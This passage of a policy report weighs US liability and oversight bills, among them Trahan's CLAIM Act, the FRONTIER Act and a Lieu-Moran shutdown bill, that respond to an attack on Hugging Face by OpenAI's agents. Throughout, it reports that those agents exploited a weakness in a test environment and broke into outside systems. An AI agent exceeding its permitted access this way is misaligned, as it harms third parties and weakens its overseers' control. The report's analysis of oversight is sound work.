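Large customers can negotiate better terms, as Ball would expect, but small ones generally have to accept what the provider offers. The ARCH Act and the AI LEAD Act would both restrict such terms, but MeriTalk and 葉 mention no similar rule in their accounts of the Hawley-Murphy bill. If the bill has none, the operator rule could push more of the civil cost onto small businesses, although no contract can transfer a criminal conviction.

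### Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act

Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on October 7, six days after Hawley and Murphy announced their bill, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) says the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes its aim as helping people harmed by AI systems sue for damages.

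Third parties are normally those outside the contract between a company and its customer. Hugging Face, the courier and the person who lost the fitness class all fit that description, and Weil thinks contracts protect such parties least.

How much the CLAIM Act would help them depends on which part of the claim it makes easier. A right to sue would help Hugging Face only a little if it still had to prove that OpenAI intended the break-in. A presumption that the developer had been careless would help more, because OpenAI holds the evidence about the test. A rule treating the agent's conduct as the developer's would go further and come close to the Rhode Island bill. The draft would also have to allow claims for purely financial loss, since that is most of what a hacked company suffers.

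Even the most generous version would not solve the problem of the $30 fitness class. Victims would also need to be able to recover legal costs, sue as a group or receive a fixed minimum sum. A minimum of, say, $1,000 per victim would turn an attack on 5,000 people into a $5 million claim, even if each had lost very little. The minimum would not reflect the chance of a catastrophe, but it would make a lab pay for frequent small break-ins.

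### Other responses to the attack

Several members of Congress proposed inspection and reporting rather than lawsuits. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, cited the attack when he introduced a bill on AI agents, on the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' role. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that he also wants the Federal Trade Commission to create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents. A House bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would have NIST write standards for identifying agents on a network and who is behind them. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations.

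Another House bill, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is meant to ensure that companies can shut down dangerous AI systems, but it would also help victims. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve the model's weights and activity records. A lab might otherwise delete or replace a research model within months. If victims could obtain the preserved weights and records, a company like Hugging Face could ask an expert to examine the same model that attacked it.

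### What the new Congress might do

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. As of early December, their clearest liability proposals were bills from individual members, Trahan's CLAIM Act and Murphy's bill with Hawley. Both would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

Lau and colleagues describe an agenda with more emphasis on oversight of AI companies, including how they disclose safety incidents. Who would lead the work is also unsettled. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their authority. On December 1 Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI.

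Trahan is also the lead Democrat on the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier developers that she wrote with Obernolte. It is the bill most likely to compete with her liability draft for attention. She is now reworking the act, possibly without him. The new version would reportedly expand incident reporting, require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors, and override only state AI laws that are less strict.

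The two authors' earlier draft illustrates the approach. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that it would require large frontier developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, and undergo outside audits. Developers that did not comply could face civil penalties and court orders.

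Such duties would fill some of the gaps the Hugging Face attack exposed. If a lab's agents broke into 300 small websites and each owner lost $4,000, many owners would never learn who did it, and no single owner would have much reason to sue. Regulators could learn from an incident report how many sites were involved, and a state attorney general could use the report to seek a court order under the Hawley-Murphy bill. Auditors could find the weakness in the test environment before the agents used it, which no damages rule can do directly.

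Under liability, the threat of damages would apply to every test a lab runs, whereas an auditor checks only at set times and against a set list. Audits and reports alone would also leave the 300 owners without compensation.

The two approaches conflict when a report becomes evidence against the company that wrote it. OpenAI cites its technical report on the attack in its defense against LASST, but the next company may decide that a full account is too risky. Federal aviation law offers a compromise by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's official conclusions about a crash out of damages suits while allowing plaintiffs to use the underlying facts. Congress could require labs to report agent incidents on similar terms, so that victims would learn what happened but have to prove fault separately.

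Preemption matters as much as anything in the CLAIM Act. A federal law that overrides only weaker state rules should let a state adopt something like the Rhode Island bill, but a court might not know whether a negligence claim is stricter or weaker than an audit requirement. A savings clause for tort claims would settle that. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers weaker than the FRONTIER Act. According to Baker Botts, it would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and would let the government ask a judge to block a model that posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Hugging Face attack caused no harm on that scale, so the government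 would have to persuade the judge that the attack showed what might happen next.

States may act before Congress does. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Iowa's new attorney general will inherit a suit against OpenAI that includes a claim about how the company tests autonomous agents.
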